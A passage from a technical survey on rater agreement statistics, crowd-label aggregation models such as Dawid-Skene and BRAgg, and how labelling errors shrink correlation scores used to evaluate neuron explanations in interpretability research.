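When the concept is rare, both raters say no to most images, so they would agree on 64% of them even if they gave those answers at random. James describes low kappa despite high agreement as one form of the "kappa paradox". The low kappa is still informative, since only 3% of the yes answers are right and the labels hardly help anyone find the concept. Kappa depends on both the raters and the images, so it is a mistake to treat it as a grade for the raters. A study that selects images likely to contain the concept will report a higher kappa than one that samples images at random, even with the same workers.

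Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa designed for unbalanced labels, estimates chance agreement differently. For the raters in the table, it gives 0.29 at 50% prevalence and 0.45 at 1%, so it rises as the yes answers become less trustworthy. Reporting percentage agreement and the share of yes answers next to any coefficient is more informative, because it lets readers see how much of a low kappa comes from prevalence.

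Rating scales have a similar problem when all the items are alike. In *Topic Modelling* (Williams, Arman and colleagues, 2024), 63 volunteers recruited through Twitter rated topic descriptions from 0 to 4, with ten ratings per description. Plain word lists did badly, and 53% of their quality ratings were 0. Raters seemed to agree strongly on one list, which received eight 0s, a 1 and a 2, but alpha for the quality of the word lists ranged only from −0.036 to 0.075 across eight datasets. Alpha compares disagreement about the same item with disagreement between ratings picked at random, and if nearly every item is bad, the two are about equal. Williams and colleagues treat low agreement as a sign that a description is hard to interpret, but raters who found all the lists equally bad would produce the same alphas.

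### Agreement on a wrong answer

Now suppose two raters look at 100 photographs, of which 20 show lizards, 20 show newts and 60 show neither. Both raters call every newt a lizard but make no other mistakes. They agree on all 100 photographs, so kappa is 1, but 20 of the photographs are mislabeled, and half of those labeled as lizards show newts. Their error rate of 20% is close to the 23% in the earlier example, where kappa was at most 0.29.

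Repeated answers from one language model can have the same problem. Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, had ChatGPT rate 300 written explanations three times each. The three sets of ratings agreed at an alpha of 0.743, slightly above the 0.721 for trained human raters. But ChatGPT mostly scored the explanations lower than the people did, and more ratings from ChatGPT alone would not have revealed that difference.

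Even experts can miss labelling errors if they share the annotators' assumptions. TACRED is a dataset of sentences labelled with the relation between two things they mention. Its creators inspected 300 examples and estimated that 6.7% were wrong, but a later team that inspected the whole dataset found 23.9%. Klie and colleagues cite these figures to argue for larger samples, but a random sample of 300 would almost never underestimate the error rate by that much, so the two teams probably disagreed about what counted as an error.

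### Where the cut-offs come from

Papers often describe their agreement as "moderate" or "substantial". These labels come from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who in 1977 named ranges of kappa: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Krippendorff set a stricter standard for alpha, accepting data as reliable from 0.8 and allowing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, a range that Landis and Koch would call substantial. Krippendorff later called 0.8 the absolute minimum and said that 0.9 would be better.

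Klie and colleagues say these boundaries are arbitrary and have no theoretical foundation. The boundaries also aren't adjusted for prevalence. If two raters each make independent errors 5% of the time, their kappa is 0.81 ("almost perfect") when the concept is in half the images and 0.14 ("slight") when it is in 1% of them.

Researchers often apply the labels to statistics they were not made for. Landis and Koch's ranges were for Cohen's kappa, but Klie and colleagues found papers that used them for Fleiss's kappa. *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), which describes a software package, applies nearly the same ranges to alpha, though it warns that the right threshold may depend on context. Other papers made up their own descriptions, and some called values below 0.3 reasonable. Klie and colleagues suggest setting a target in advance, for example from a pilot with experts or earlier studies of a similar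 task. Such a target at least shows what careful people can achieve on the same question.

### Why an average can be reliable when single ratings are not

A single rating reflects both the item and the person who rated it. Averaging several ratings keeps the part that comes from the item and reduces the part that comes from the raters. If $k$ raters deviate independently, the variance they add falls to $1/k$ of its original size. Putting that into the ICC gives the Spearman–Brown formula, where $\rho$ is the reliability of one rating and $\rho_k$ is the reliability of the average:

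$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on WordSim, a dataset of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.59, so the formula predicts 13 × 0.59 / (1 + 12 × 0.59), or 0.95, for the average of all 13. They then collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair on MTurk and compared them. Single ratings agreed at 0.574, and the averages at 0.940.

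The benefit of a few extra ratings depends on the starting point:

| Reliability of one rating | Average of 3 | Average of 10 | Average of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Three raters per item, a common number in explanation studies, is therefore enough for some questions and far too few for others. Even 24 can be too few. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 people on Prolific rated 85 explanations of how an input would have to change to alter a model's prediction, with about 24 sets of ratings per explanation. Agreement between individuals was low, and the averages were more reliable but "still modest". The explanations may have been too similar for raters to tell apart, since their average scores clustered around 2.1 on a four-point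 scale, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters are interchangeable, so *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) treats the formula's prediction as an upper bound when they are not. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, with a single-rater ICC of only 0.269. Their disagreements were systematic and came from different clinical frameworks, so the average of their scores may represent a view that none of them holds.

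The formula also applies only to averages. Many studies combine concept labels by majority vote on yes-or-no questions, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for those votes. To measure the reliability of those votes, a researcher can collect a second set and compare the results, or approximate a second set by resampling the first.

### Agreement in interpretability studies

Huang and colleagues first tried MTurk, admitting only workers in the United States with an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 5,000 approved tasks. The workers used seven-point scales to rate how informative and clear explanations were, and their alpha was 0.139. The researchers then hired graduate students, showed them examples of low, moderate and high quality, and required at least nine right answers out of ten on a test. Seven of the eight candidates eventually passed, and their alpha was 0.721.

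Both the raters and their training changed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to MTurk. Students who have learned the researchers' standard will agree more, whether or not that standard matches what other readers find clear. The alpha of 0.721 also comes from pooling three datasets, two of which had alphas of only about 0.67 on their own. If explanations in one dataset are generally better than in another, pooling adds easy distinctions and raises alpha.

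Agreement also varies with the question. For *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?* (Saha, Hase and colleagues, 2022), MTurk workers who had passed a qualification test judged explanations of common-sense puzzles. They agreed most about grammar and least about whether an explanation would apply to other cases. They also agreed less on hard puzzles than on easy ones.

Two other studies defend their low agreement. *SalKG* (2021) asked people whether explanations of answers to common-sense questions were useful, and concluded that a poor match with human judgment does not necessarily mean a poor explanation. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) argues that its purpose was to record subjective ratings, including their noise. Both arguments are reasonable if people's opinions differ, but careless clicking would produce the same low figures. Asking some raters the same question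 twice would help to distinguish real disagreement from carelessness, because a genuine opinion should be more stable than a random click.

At the other end of the range, two interpretability researchers agreed closely when they rated how plausible explanations of sparse autoencoder features were for *From Input to Output* (2026). The table collects these figures, which come from different statistics and mixtures of items, so small differences between rows mean little.

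| Study | Judgment | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and colleagues | Whether a concept is in an image | MTurk workers | Fleiss's kappa 0.395 in a validation test; 0.274 and 0.191 for two models in the main study |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | Same, for the concepts in the validation test | Three of the paper's authors | Fleiss's kappa 0.774 |
| Huang and colleagues | Informativeness and clarity of written explanations | MTurk workers | Alpha 0.139 |
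| Huang and colleagues | Same | Trained graduate students | Alpha 0.721 |
| Saha and colleagues | Grammar of explanations | MTurk workers who passed a test | Alpha 0.63 (easy puzzles), 0.61 (hard) |
| Saha and colleagues | Support for the answer | Same | Alpha 0.51 (easy), 0.43 (hard) |
| Saha and colleagues | Whether the explanation generalises | Same | Alpha 0.45 (easy), 0.37 (hard) |
| *SalKG* | Usefulness of explanations | User-study participants | Fleiss's kappa 0.209 (coarse explanations), 0.130 (fine) |
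| *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* | Correctness, utility and consistency | Human raters | Weighted kappa 0.42, 0.30 and 0.33 |
| Williams and colleagues | Quality of topic descriptions | Volunteers from Twitter | Alpha 0.216 to 0.522 (extended descriptions), −0.036 to 0.075 (word lists) |
| Chouman and colleagues | Ratings in a study of a query tool | Nine evaluators | Alpha 0.021 |
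| *From Input to Output* | Plausibility of feature explanations | Two researchers | Weighted kappa 0.841; kappa 0.826 for pass or fail |

None of the crowdworkers' agreement scores reaches Krippendorff's threshold of 0.667, even for the factual question of whether a concept is in an image. The three authors agreed much more on that question (0.774), which suggests that much of the crowd's disagreement was avoidable. But they had designed the study together and probably shared an idea of what each concept covered, so careful outsiders might agree less than they did.

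The highest figures in the table are also uncertain. In *From Input to Output*, the researchers disagreed about pass or fail on three of 40 features. Their kappa was 0.826, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.64 to 1. Klie and colleagues recommend about 500 items to estimate a kappa or alpha near 0.8 to within 0.05.

Many studies report no agreement figure. Klie and colleagues examined 298 papers that introduced human-annotated text datasets and found that only 52% reported one. None gave a confidence interval. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023) found that 58 of 173 papers using human evaluation (34%) reported agreement. Neither survey is specific to interpretability, so the rate in that field may differ. Some study designs make agreement impossible to calculate. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five raters judged the interpretability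 of 150 features from one language model, 30 features each, so no two people rated the same feature.

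## Can statistical models recover the right answer from noisy votes?

Agreement statistics describe how consistent raters are, but a researcher needs one label for each image to score an interpretability method. Aggregation combines several ratings of an item into a single label or probability. The simplest approach is a majority vote, which weights all workers equally. Other approaches estimate how often each worker is wrong, even without an answer key, and give more weight to the reliable ones.

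### Majority vote

Suppose three raters look at a photograph and each is wrong 23% of the time, the estimate for MTurk in *Beyond Top Activations*. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong whenever at least two of them are:

$$3 \times 0.23^2 \times 0.77 + 0.23^3 = 0.134$$

A majority vote therefore errs 13.4% of the time with three raters. With nine raters, it errs only 3.5% of the time.

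This calculation assumes that every image is equally hard. The same researchers also fitted a distribution in which the error rate varies between images (a beta distribution with parameters 0.75 and 2.5). The average is still 23%, but nearly everyone gets some images right and most people get certain others wrong. Extra raters then help much less:

| Raters per image | Majority wrong if all images are equally hard | Majority wrong if difficulty varies |
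|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| 9 | 3.5% | 15.1% |

In the fitted distribution, workers are more likely to be wrong than right on about 12% of images. Collecting more votes on those images makes a wrong majority more likely. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in ImageNet's labels, which served as the reference answers.

### How the Dawid-Skene model works

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered medical records, where several doctors may write down different answers for one patient and nobody knows the true one. Their latent-truth model estimates the right answers and each doctor's error rates together.

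The model assigns each worker a confusion matrix, a table of how often the worker gives each answer for each true answer. For a yes-or-no question, two rates determine the table, how often the worker says yes when the concept is present and how often they say yes when it is absent. The table therefore distinguishes a worker who overlooks lizards from one who reports lizards that aren't there, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

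If we knew these matrices, Bayes's rule would give the probability of each answer for each item:

$$P(z_i = k \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi_k \prod_{j} \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the true category of item $i$, $\pi_k$ is the prevalence of category $k$, and $y_{ij}$ is worker $j$'s vote. $\theta_{j,k,y}$ is the probability that worker $j$ answers $y$ when the truth is $k$.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case in which the formula overturns a majority. In terms of photographs, suppose 20% contain a lizard. Two workers say yes to one photograph and a third says no. The first worker says yes to 75% of lizards and 40% of other photographs, the second to 65% and 30%, and the third to 90% and 20%. The two possibilities then have these weights:

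$$\text{lizard: } 0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.1 = 0.00975$$

$$\text{no lizard: } 0.8 \times 0.40 \times 0.30 \times 0.8 = 0.0768$$

The probability of a lizard is 0.00975 divided by the sum of the two, or 0.11, although the vote was two to one in favour. It is low partly because lizards are rare here and partly because the third worker, who voted against, is better than the other two. If half the photographs contained a lizard, the probability would still be only 0.34.

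The formula also works with some bad workers. If someone says yes to 90% of photographs regardless of what they show, a yes from them multiplies both weights by 0.9, which leaves the ratio between the weights unchanged. A worker who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, once the model has estimated their confusion matrix correctly.

Since nobody knows the matrices in advance, the method estimates them in rounds:

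1. Guess the probability that each image contains the concept, for example from its share of yes votes.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and calculate the prevalence and each worker's confusion matrix from them.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability for each image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. Step 2 is its M-step and step 3 its E-step. Here it is on four photographs:

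| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Worker B | yes | no | no | no |
| Worker C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Share of yes votes | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Probability after one round | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| After two rounds | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0 |
| In the end | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The vote shares add up to two, so the first estimate is that two of the four photographs show lizards. Worker C said yes to photographs 1 and 2, which together count as 1.67 lizards, so C's estimated rate of finding lizards is 1.67/2, or 83%. The same photographs count as 0.33 non-lizards, so C's estimated false alarm rate is 0.33/2, or 17%. The same arithmetic gives A a 100% rate of finding lizards and a 50% false alarm rate, and gives B rates of 50% and 0%. For photograph 2, the weights are 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.83 for a lizard and 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.17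 against. The estimated probability that it shows a lizard is therefore 0.83, and each further round halves the gap between this probability and 1.

The procedure estimates that worker C never makes a mistake, from only four photographs and no answer key. Passonneau and Carpenter add a small count to every cell of the matrices, which stops probabilities from reaching exactly 0 or 1. Four photographs are still too few, because the method needs workers who each label many items that other people have labelled too.

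Passonneau and Carpenter paid 228 MTurk workers to choose the dictionary sense of 45 words. Most words appeared in about 1,000 sentences, and each sentence received up to 25 labels. For 42 of the words, the statistical model assigned a probability above 0.99 to at least 80% of the labels it inferred. Trained students had agreed poorly on many of the same words, with an alpha below 0.5 for 20 of them.

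The accuracy of those probabilities depends on the model's assumptions, and the study had no independent answer key to test them against. The students' labels matched the crowd's most popular answer more often than the model's answer. Passonneau and Carpenter argue that the model's labels are better than the students', but the comparison would look the same if the model had sometimes overruled a correct vote.

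### Hard items and guessing workers

A Dawid-Skene worker is as likely to miss a lizard in plain view as one behind a leaf. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, adds a difficulty for each item. The probability that worker $j$ labels item $i$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j \beta_i}}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the worker's ability and $\beta_i$ is how easy the item is. Ability 0 means guessing, and a negative ability means being wrong more often than right. A worker with ability 1.2 is right 77% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1. This rises to 97% if the easiness is 3 and falls to 57% if it is 0.25.

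In exchange, GLAD has only one ability parameter per worker. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that it therefore cannot represent someone who rarely raises a false alarm but often overlooks the concept.

MACE, a model that Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, assumes that on each item a worker either knows the answer and gives it or guesses without looking, according to a personal habit. It estimates how often each worker guesses and what the habit is. A worker who guesses 46% of the time by tossing a coin has an error rate of 23%. If he instead leaves the image unmarked whenever he guesses, he misses 46% of the lizards but never marks anything else by mistake.

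For yes-or-no questions, MACE and Dawid-Skene can describe the same workers, apart from those who do worse than chance. The difference grows with the number of possible answers. With ten categories, Dawid-Skene's confusion matrix needs 90 numbers per worker and MACE needs ten, so MACE can work with fewer ratings. But MACE cannot represent a worker who reliably mistakes newts for lizards, because in MACE, workers err only when they guess, and their guesses don't depend on the picture.

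### When the models beat a majority vote

Three earlier benchmarks put Dawid-Skene among the best methods, according to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023). One of them was *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017). More recently, Singer and colleagues compared several methods on 16 datasets of binary labels for which they had reference answers. They measured how much of the rarer class each method found, and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes:

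| Method | Rare items found, all datasets | Balanced accuracy, all datasets | Rare items found, under five ratings per item | Balanced accuracy, under five ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73% | 81% | 69% | 79% |
| Dawid-Skene | 81% | 84% | 68% | 79% |
| GLAD | 72% | 81% | 52% | 73% |
| PLAT | 86% | 82% | 87% | 79% |
| CC-Rasch | 86% | 85% | 82% | 79% |

Across all the datasets, Dawid-Skene found more of the rare items than a majority vote did. With fewer than five ratings per item, it did no better than a majority vote on average, and GLAD did much worse. GLAD has to estimate a difficulty for every item, and three or four votes provide very little data for that.

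The result for sparse ratings is weakly supported, since Singer and colleagues put only two datasets in that group. On one set of product labels with exactly three ratings per item, Dawid-Skene did raise the F1 score, which penalises both missed items and false alarms, from 0.77 to 0.84. Three ratings per item can be enough if each worker has rated many items, because the model estimates a worker's reliability from everything they label.

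*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, a theoretical paper from 2013, gives one example where a statistical model recovers the right answer and one where it fails. If most workers are spammers, they outvote the experts, but the paper's Dawid-Skene estimator can identify the experts and follow them. If there are two types of item and some workers are experts in only one, the estimator gives those workers most of the weight and mislabels the other type. The second case could easily arise in a neuron study, where one worker may label animals, tools and textures.

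#### Rare concepts

Singer and colleagues designed CC-Rasch for inspection work, where the most important defects are also the rarest. They prove that majority-vote errors disappear as the number of independent workers grows, if the average worker is right more than half the time on every class. This condition fails if the average worker misses 60% of defects, and adding workers then makes the majority more likely to miss them.

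CC-Rasch therefore gives each worker a separate ability for each class, and each item a separate difficulty. The probability of a correct answer, when the true class is $k$, is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_{j,k}-\beta_{i,k})}}$$

The method found 86% of the rare items, but so did PLAT, a much simpler method. *Imbalanced Multiple Noisy Labeling for Supervised Learning* describes how PLAT sets a threshold for the share of yes votes, without needing any information about the workers or the prevalence.

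CC-Rasch and PLAT find more rare items partly by accepting more false alarms. On the product labels, CC-Rasch found 83% of the rare class, compared with 64% for Dawid-Skene, but its F1 score was 0.71, below the 0.77 of a plain majority vote. PLAT found 89%, with an F1 score of 0.57. An inspector may accept more false alarms because a missed defect is dangerous, but a researcher scoring neuron explanations has no such reason to accept them.

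### Bayesian Rating Aggregation

The neuron study by Oikarinen and colleagues collected three ratings per image and used a simpler model, Bayesian Rating Aggregation (BRAgg). Every worker has the same error rate $\eta$, and misses are as common as false alarms. If $a$ of $m$ workers say yes, the label for the image is the probability that the concept is present:

$$c = \frac{\beta\,(1-\eta)^{a}\,\eta^{m-a}}{\beta\,(1-\eta)^{a}\,\eta^{m-a} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^{a}\,(1-\eta)^{m-a}}$$

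The prior $\beta$ is the probability before anyone has voted. It can be the same for all images (the study used 0.05), or it can be set for each image using SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits a picture.

The formula is easier to follow in odds. A prior of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19. With an error rate of 23%, each yes vote multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or 3.35, and each no vote divides them by the same number. Two yes votes and one no therefore multiply the odds by 3.35 once, which gives a probability of 0.15:

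| Yes votes out of three | Prior 0.01 | Prior 0.05 | Prior 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.997 |

With the flat prior of 0.05, the concept is still unlikely after two yes votes out of three, and three yes votes raise its probability to only 0.66. This is reasonable if the assumptions hold, because most yes votes for a rare concept are false alarms. When all images share the same prior, though, BRAgg never ranks an image with fewer yes votes above one with more. It only changes the spacing between their scores, and in the study's first version it performed about as well as a majority vote.

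The image model's prior affects the label more. If SigLIP gives a photograph a probability of 0.9, the label is still 0.73 when two of three workers say no. If SigLIP gives it 0.01, the label is only 0.27 even when all three say yes. The first version capped SigLIP's probabilities at 0.999 and assumed an error rate of 13%, so a photograph at the cap would still get a label of 0.77 if all three workers said no.

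In a simulation, BRAgg with the SigLIP prior needed two to ten times fewer raters than the best simpler method to reach the same accuracy. But its labels depend partly on the image model's predictions. Combining these with the crowd's votes is sensible if SigLIP and the crowd make different mistakes. It is riskier when an explanation method being tested also relies on SigLIP, as one in the study did, because a SigLIP error could then affect both the explanation and the label used to score it.

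#### How much depends on the error rate

The first version of the study estimated the error rate at 13%, from five neurons with 300 images each. The final version used ten neurons with 600 images each and estimated it at 23%. With a prior of 0.05, the higher error rate lowers the probability that a unanimous yes is correct from 0.94 to 0.66.

A single error rate also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. Suppose workers miss 44% of lizards but report one in only 2% of photographs without lizards. On a test set that is half lizards, their error rate is also 23%. If the prior probability of a lizard is 0.05 and two of three such workers vote yes, the probability rises to 0.95, but BRAgg would give 0.15. If reference answers are available, it would be better to measure the two error rates separately and use both in the formula.

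The researchers also let the error rate vary between images, using the distribution from the start of this section, but this did slightly worse than using a single rate. They suggest that even nine ratings per image may be too few to tell how hard each image is. The correlation score also ignores the overall scale of the labels, which probably matters too. With varying difficulty and a prior of 0.05, two yes votes out of three give a label of about 0.10, and three give 0.36. Both values are lower than before, but the second is still about four times the first.

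The choice of flat prior made little difference for the same reason, and values from 0.02 to 0.2 all worked well. Reading the labels as probabilities requires more care, because a photograph with three yes votes contains the concept 66% of the time under one set of assumptions and 36% under the other, even though both sets have the same average error rate.

### When workers share a mistake

Dawid-Skene, GLAD, MACE and BRAgg all assume that workers make their mistakes independently once the true answer, and in GLAD the difficulty, is fixed. In the earlier example of 100 photographs, 20 show lizards, 20 show newts and 60 show neither. Suppose two workers call every newt a lizard, and a third gets everything right. Starting from the vote shares, Dawid-Skene labels 40 photographs as lizards. It estimates that the two mistaken workers are perfect and that the third misses half the lizards. A majority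 vote would mislabel the same 20 photographs, but unlike Dawid-Skene, it would not report those labels as nearly certain or give less weight to the accurate worker.

The same thing can happen in medicine, where two diagnostic tests may fail on the same patients. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, simulated how linked errors affect estimates of the latent truth. In one set-up, two accurate observers shared some of their mistakes and a third, less accurate observer did not. When the link was at half its maximum strength, the average estimate of prevalence was 7%, while the true value was 5%.

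A few gold items can reveal a shared mistake if they include the confusing cases. If workers mistake newts for lizards, for example, clear photographs of lizards would not expose the error. If most workers gave the opposite of the right answer, their votes would be indistinguishable from those of good workers with the labels swapped. Passonneau and Carpenter note that the model could not then tell true answers from false ones, although they found no sign of such workers in their own data.

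Estimating each worker's accuracy also requires enough ratings from that worker. A worker who completes ten screens of 15 images labels 150 images. If 5% of them contain the concept, that leaves only seven or eight relevant images. Even with a perfect answer key, an estimate of the share of these that the worker misses would have a margin of error of almost 30 percentage points. Passonneau and Carpenter encouraged their workers to do many tasks for each word so that they could estimate accuracy more precisely. BRAgg avoids the problem by using one error rate for everyone, but this gives a careless worker's vote the same weight as a careful one's.

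### Questions with more than one right answer

Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen (2020) argue in *Would you describe a leopard as yellow?* that yes and no are both valid answers to the title question, because people draw the line between yellow and brown in different places. They asked workers on Prolific whether they agreed with statements about things and their properties, with ten workers per statement. Some statements were deliberately ambiguous, such as one about whether a trumpeter can fly, since a trumpeter can be a musician or a bird.

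The three researchers labelled 154 of the statements themselves. Their agreement was a kappa of 0.51 at first and 0.72 after discussion. They never settled on an answer for 23 statements, which they treated as having no wrong answers. They had deliberately included statements on which the crowd disagreed, so we can't use 23 in 154 to estimate how common such cases are.

To find careless workers without penalising honest disagreement, Sommerauer and colleagues checked whether people contradicted themselves, for instance by calling a property both typical and unusual for the same thing. Agreement among workers was generally low, but the labels selected by this test were accurate. The test keeps workers who disagree with the others but are consistent, whom a filter based on agreement might remove.

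Plank (2022) argues that variation between human labels should inform how people build and evaluate models, and should not all be treated as noise. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, warn that standard aggregation can silence equally valid minority opinions. They studied sexism detection, where a majority vote could remove the view of the people a remark is aimed at. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) suggest letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable instead of picking just one.

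A latent-truth model is wrong for such questions because it estimates the probability that the answer is yes, not the share of people who say yes. Suppose 60 of 100 people say a leopard is yellow. The share of yes votes is 0.6, and it will stay near 0.6 if another thousand people answer. BRAgg, with an error rate of 23%, turns the same votes into near certainty that the leopard is yellow, because it treats the other 40 answers as mistakes.

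Disagreement can also point to a fault in the categories. In Passonneau and Carpenter's data, the students often labeled the verb "meet" as "fill or meet a want or need" where the crowd chose "satisfy a condition or restriction". The next edition of the dictionary dropped the crowd's sense. The noun "date" had a similar split, but there the dictionary dropped the students' sense. Estimating worker accuracy could not have settled which group was right, because the senses overlapped.

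Many questions do have one right answer. A photograph either contains a lizard or doesn't, and in the two-image prediction task of Zimmermann and colleagues, the network's activations determine which image is correct. Keeping every vote in such tasks would treat misclicks as opinions. The neuron study's authors agreed with each other far more than the crowdworkers did, so most of the crowd's disagreement probably didn't come from real ambiguity.

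But both kinds of question can appear in one study. Oikarinen and colleagues measured the error rate on concepts they had chosen for being clear, such as "lizard". In the main study, workers also judged explanations that language models had written, including "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature". People could reasonably disagree over whether a dull green hedge fits that description. One method sometimes produced the explanation "Undetermined Selectivity", for which no photograph has a correct label. Rejecting such an explanation before the study would make more sense than estimating a probability from three people's answers.

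## How do labelling errors distort the scores built on them?

Random mistakes in the concept labels make a correlation score noisier and move it towards zero. More images would reduce the noise but not the shift, which is largest for explanations that name rare concepts.

### How random errors shrink a correlation

Let $c$ be the true label of an image (1 if the concept is present, 0 if not) and $\tilde c$ the label a worker gives. Suppose the worker is wrong with probability $e$, whatever the image shows and however strongly the unit responds to it. The chance of a yes is then $e$ when the concept is absent and $1-e$ when it is present:

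$$E[\tilde c \mid c] = e + (1-2e)\,c$$

The covariance between the labels and the activations therefore shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. The standard deviation of the labels changes too, because the share of yes labels moves from the prevalence $p$ to a new value $q$. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations gives

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\,(1-2e)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

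If 500 of a dataset's 50,000 images show a lizard, and one rater labels each image at the 23% error rate that the neuron study estimates for MTurk, the raters will give about 385 correct yes labels and 11,385 false ones. These errors raise the share of yes labels from 1% to 23.5% and multiply the correlation by 0.13, so a unit whose true correlation with "lizard" is 0.50 will appear to have a correlation of 0.06.

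The table repeats the calculation for other concepts with a true correlation of 0.50, assuming that raters err independently and that all images are equally hard:

| Share of images with the concept | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The last row is the prevalence of a single ImageNet class, which has 50 of the 50,000 validation images.

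Oikarinen and colleagues label only a sample of the images and favour those likely to contain the concept, which makes the sample's labels look more balanced. They then weight each image so that the sample represents the whole dataset, so a false positive on an image unlikely to contain the concept counts for many similar images. Sampling this way therefore saves money but doesn't remove the shrinkage in scores.

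### Why rare concepts lose

When a concept is much rarer than the errors, $q$ is close to $e$, and the factor is roughly proportional to the square root of the concept's prevalence. If one such concept is a hundred times rarer than another, an equally good explanation of it scores about a tenth as much.

Labelling errors can make the worse of two explanations score higher. Suppose a unit responds strongly to lizards and weakly to other reptiles. Lizards appear in 1% of images and reptiles of any kind in 3%, and the unit's true correlation is 0.50 with "lizard" and 0.40 with "reptile". With one rater per image, "lizard" scores 0.06 and "reptile" 0.09. With nine raters, the scores rise to 0.22 and 0.26, but "reptile" is still higher.

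If the unit responds only to lizards, random labelling errors can't reverse the expected order of the scores for "lizard" and a rival explanation, but they can shrink the gap until chance determines which scores higher. If the rival is "animal" and 40% of images contain animals, the true scores are 0.50 for "lizard" and 0.06 for "animal". With one rater per image, they fall to 0.06 and 0.03.

In principle, a researcher could correct the observed score by dividing it by the shrinkage factor. This requires knowing the error rate and the prevalence, and for rare concepts a small mistake in the error rate causes a large mistake in the inferred prevalence. In the lizard example, 23.5% of the labels are yes. A researcher who believes the error rate is 22% when it is actually 23% would infer that lizards are in 2.7% of images when they are in 1%, and would correct the score to 0.29 instead of 0.50.

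### Errors that are not random

For a rare concept, false alarms lower the correlation far more than misses do. If workers miss 23% of the lizards and raise no false alarms, the correlation of 0.50 falls only to 0.44. If they find every lizard but also mark 23% of the other images, it falls to 0.09. The workers from the previous section, who miss 44% of lizards and raise false alarms on 2% of other images, would lower it to 0.17, although their error rate on a balanced test set is also 23%.

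Errors can also raise a score. Suppose a unit responds equally to lizards and newts and to nothing else, and there are 500 images of each. Its true correlation with "lizard" is 0.70. If the workers call every newt a lizard, the labels match the unit perfectly and the score is 1. The formula doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that errors are unrelated to the unit's activation. That assumption fails when a network confuses the same similar-looking things as people do, which may happen.

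### How many ImageNet labels are wrong?

The discussion so far treats the true labels as known. In practice, researchers take them from a standard dataset that people also labelled. For ImageNet, a search engine supplied candidate pictures for each class, and MTurk workers confirmed which ones belonged to it.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They used a model's predictions to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged item (or a sample, for the two largest datasets) to five MTurk workers, who could choose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers confirmed it. Error rates averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to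 10.1% for QuickDraw's doodles.

In ImageNet, this procedure confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. It could not find errors the model did not flag, so experts also examined 1,934 flagged and unflagged images. They judged 16% of the unflagged labels to be wrong, which puts the total error rate nearer 20%.

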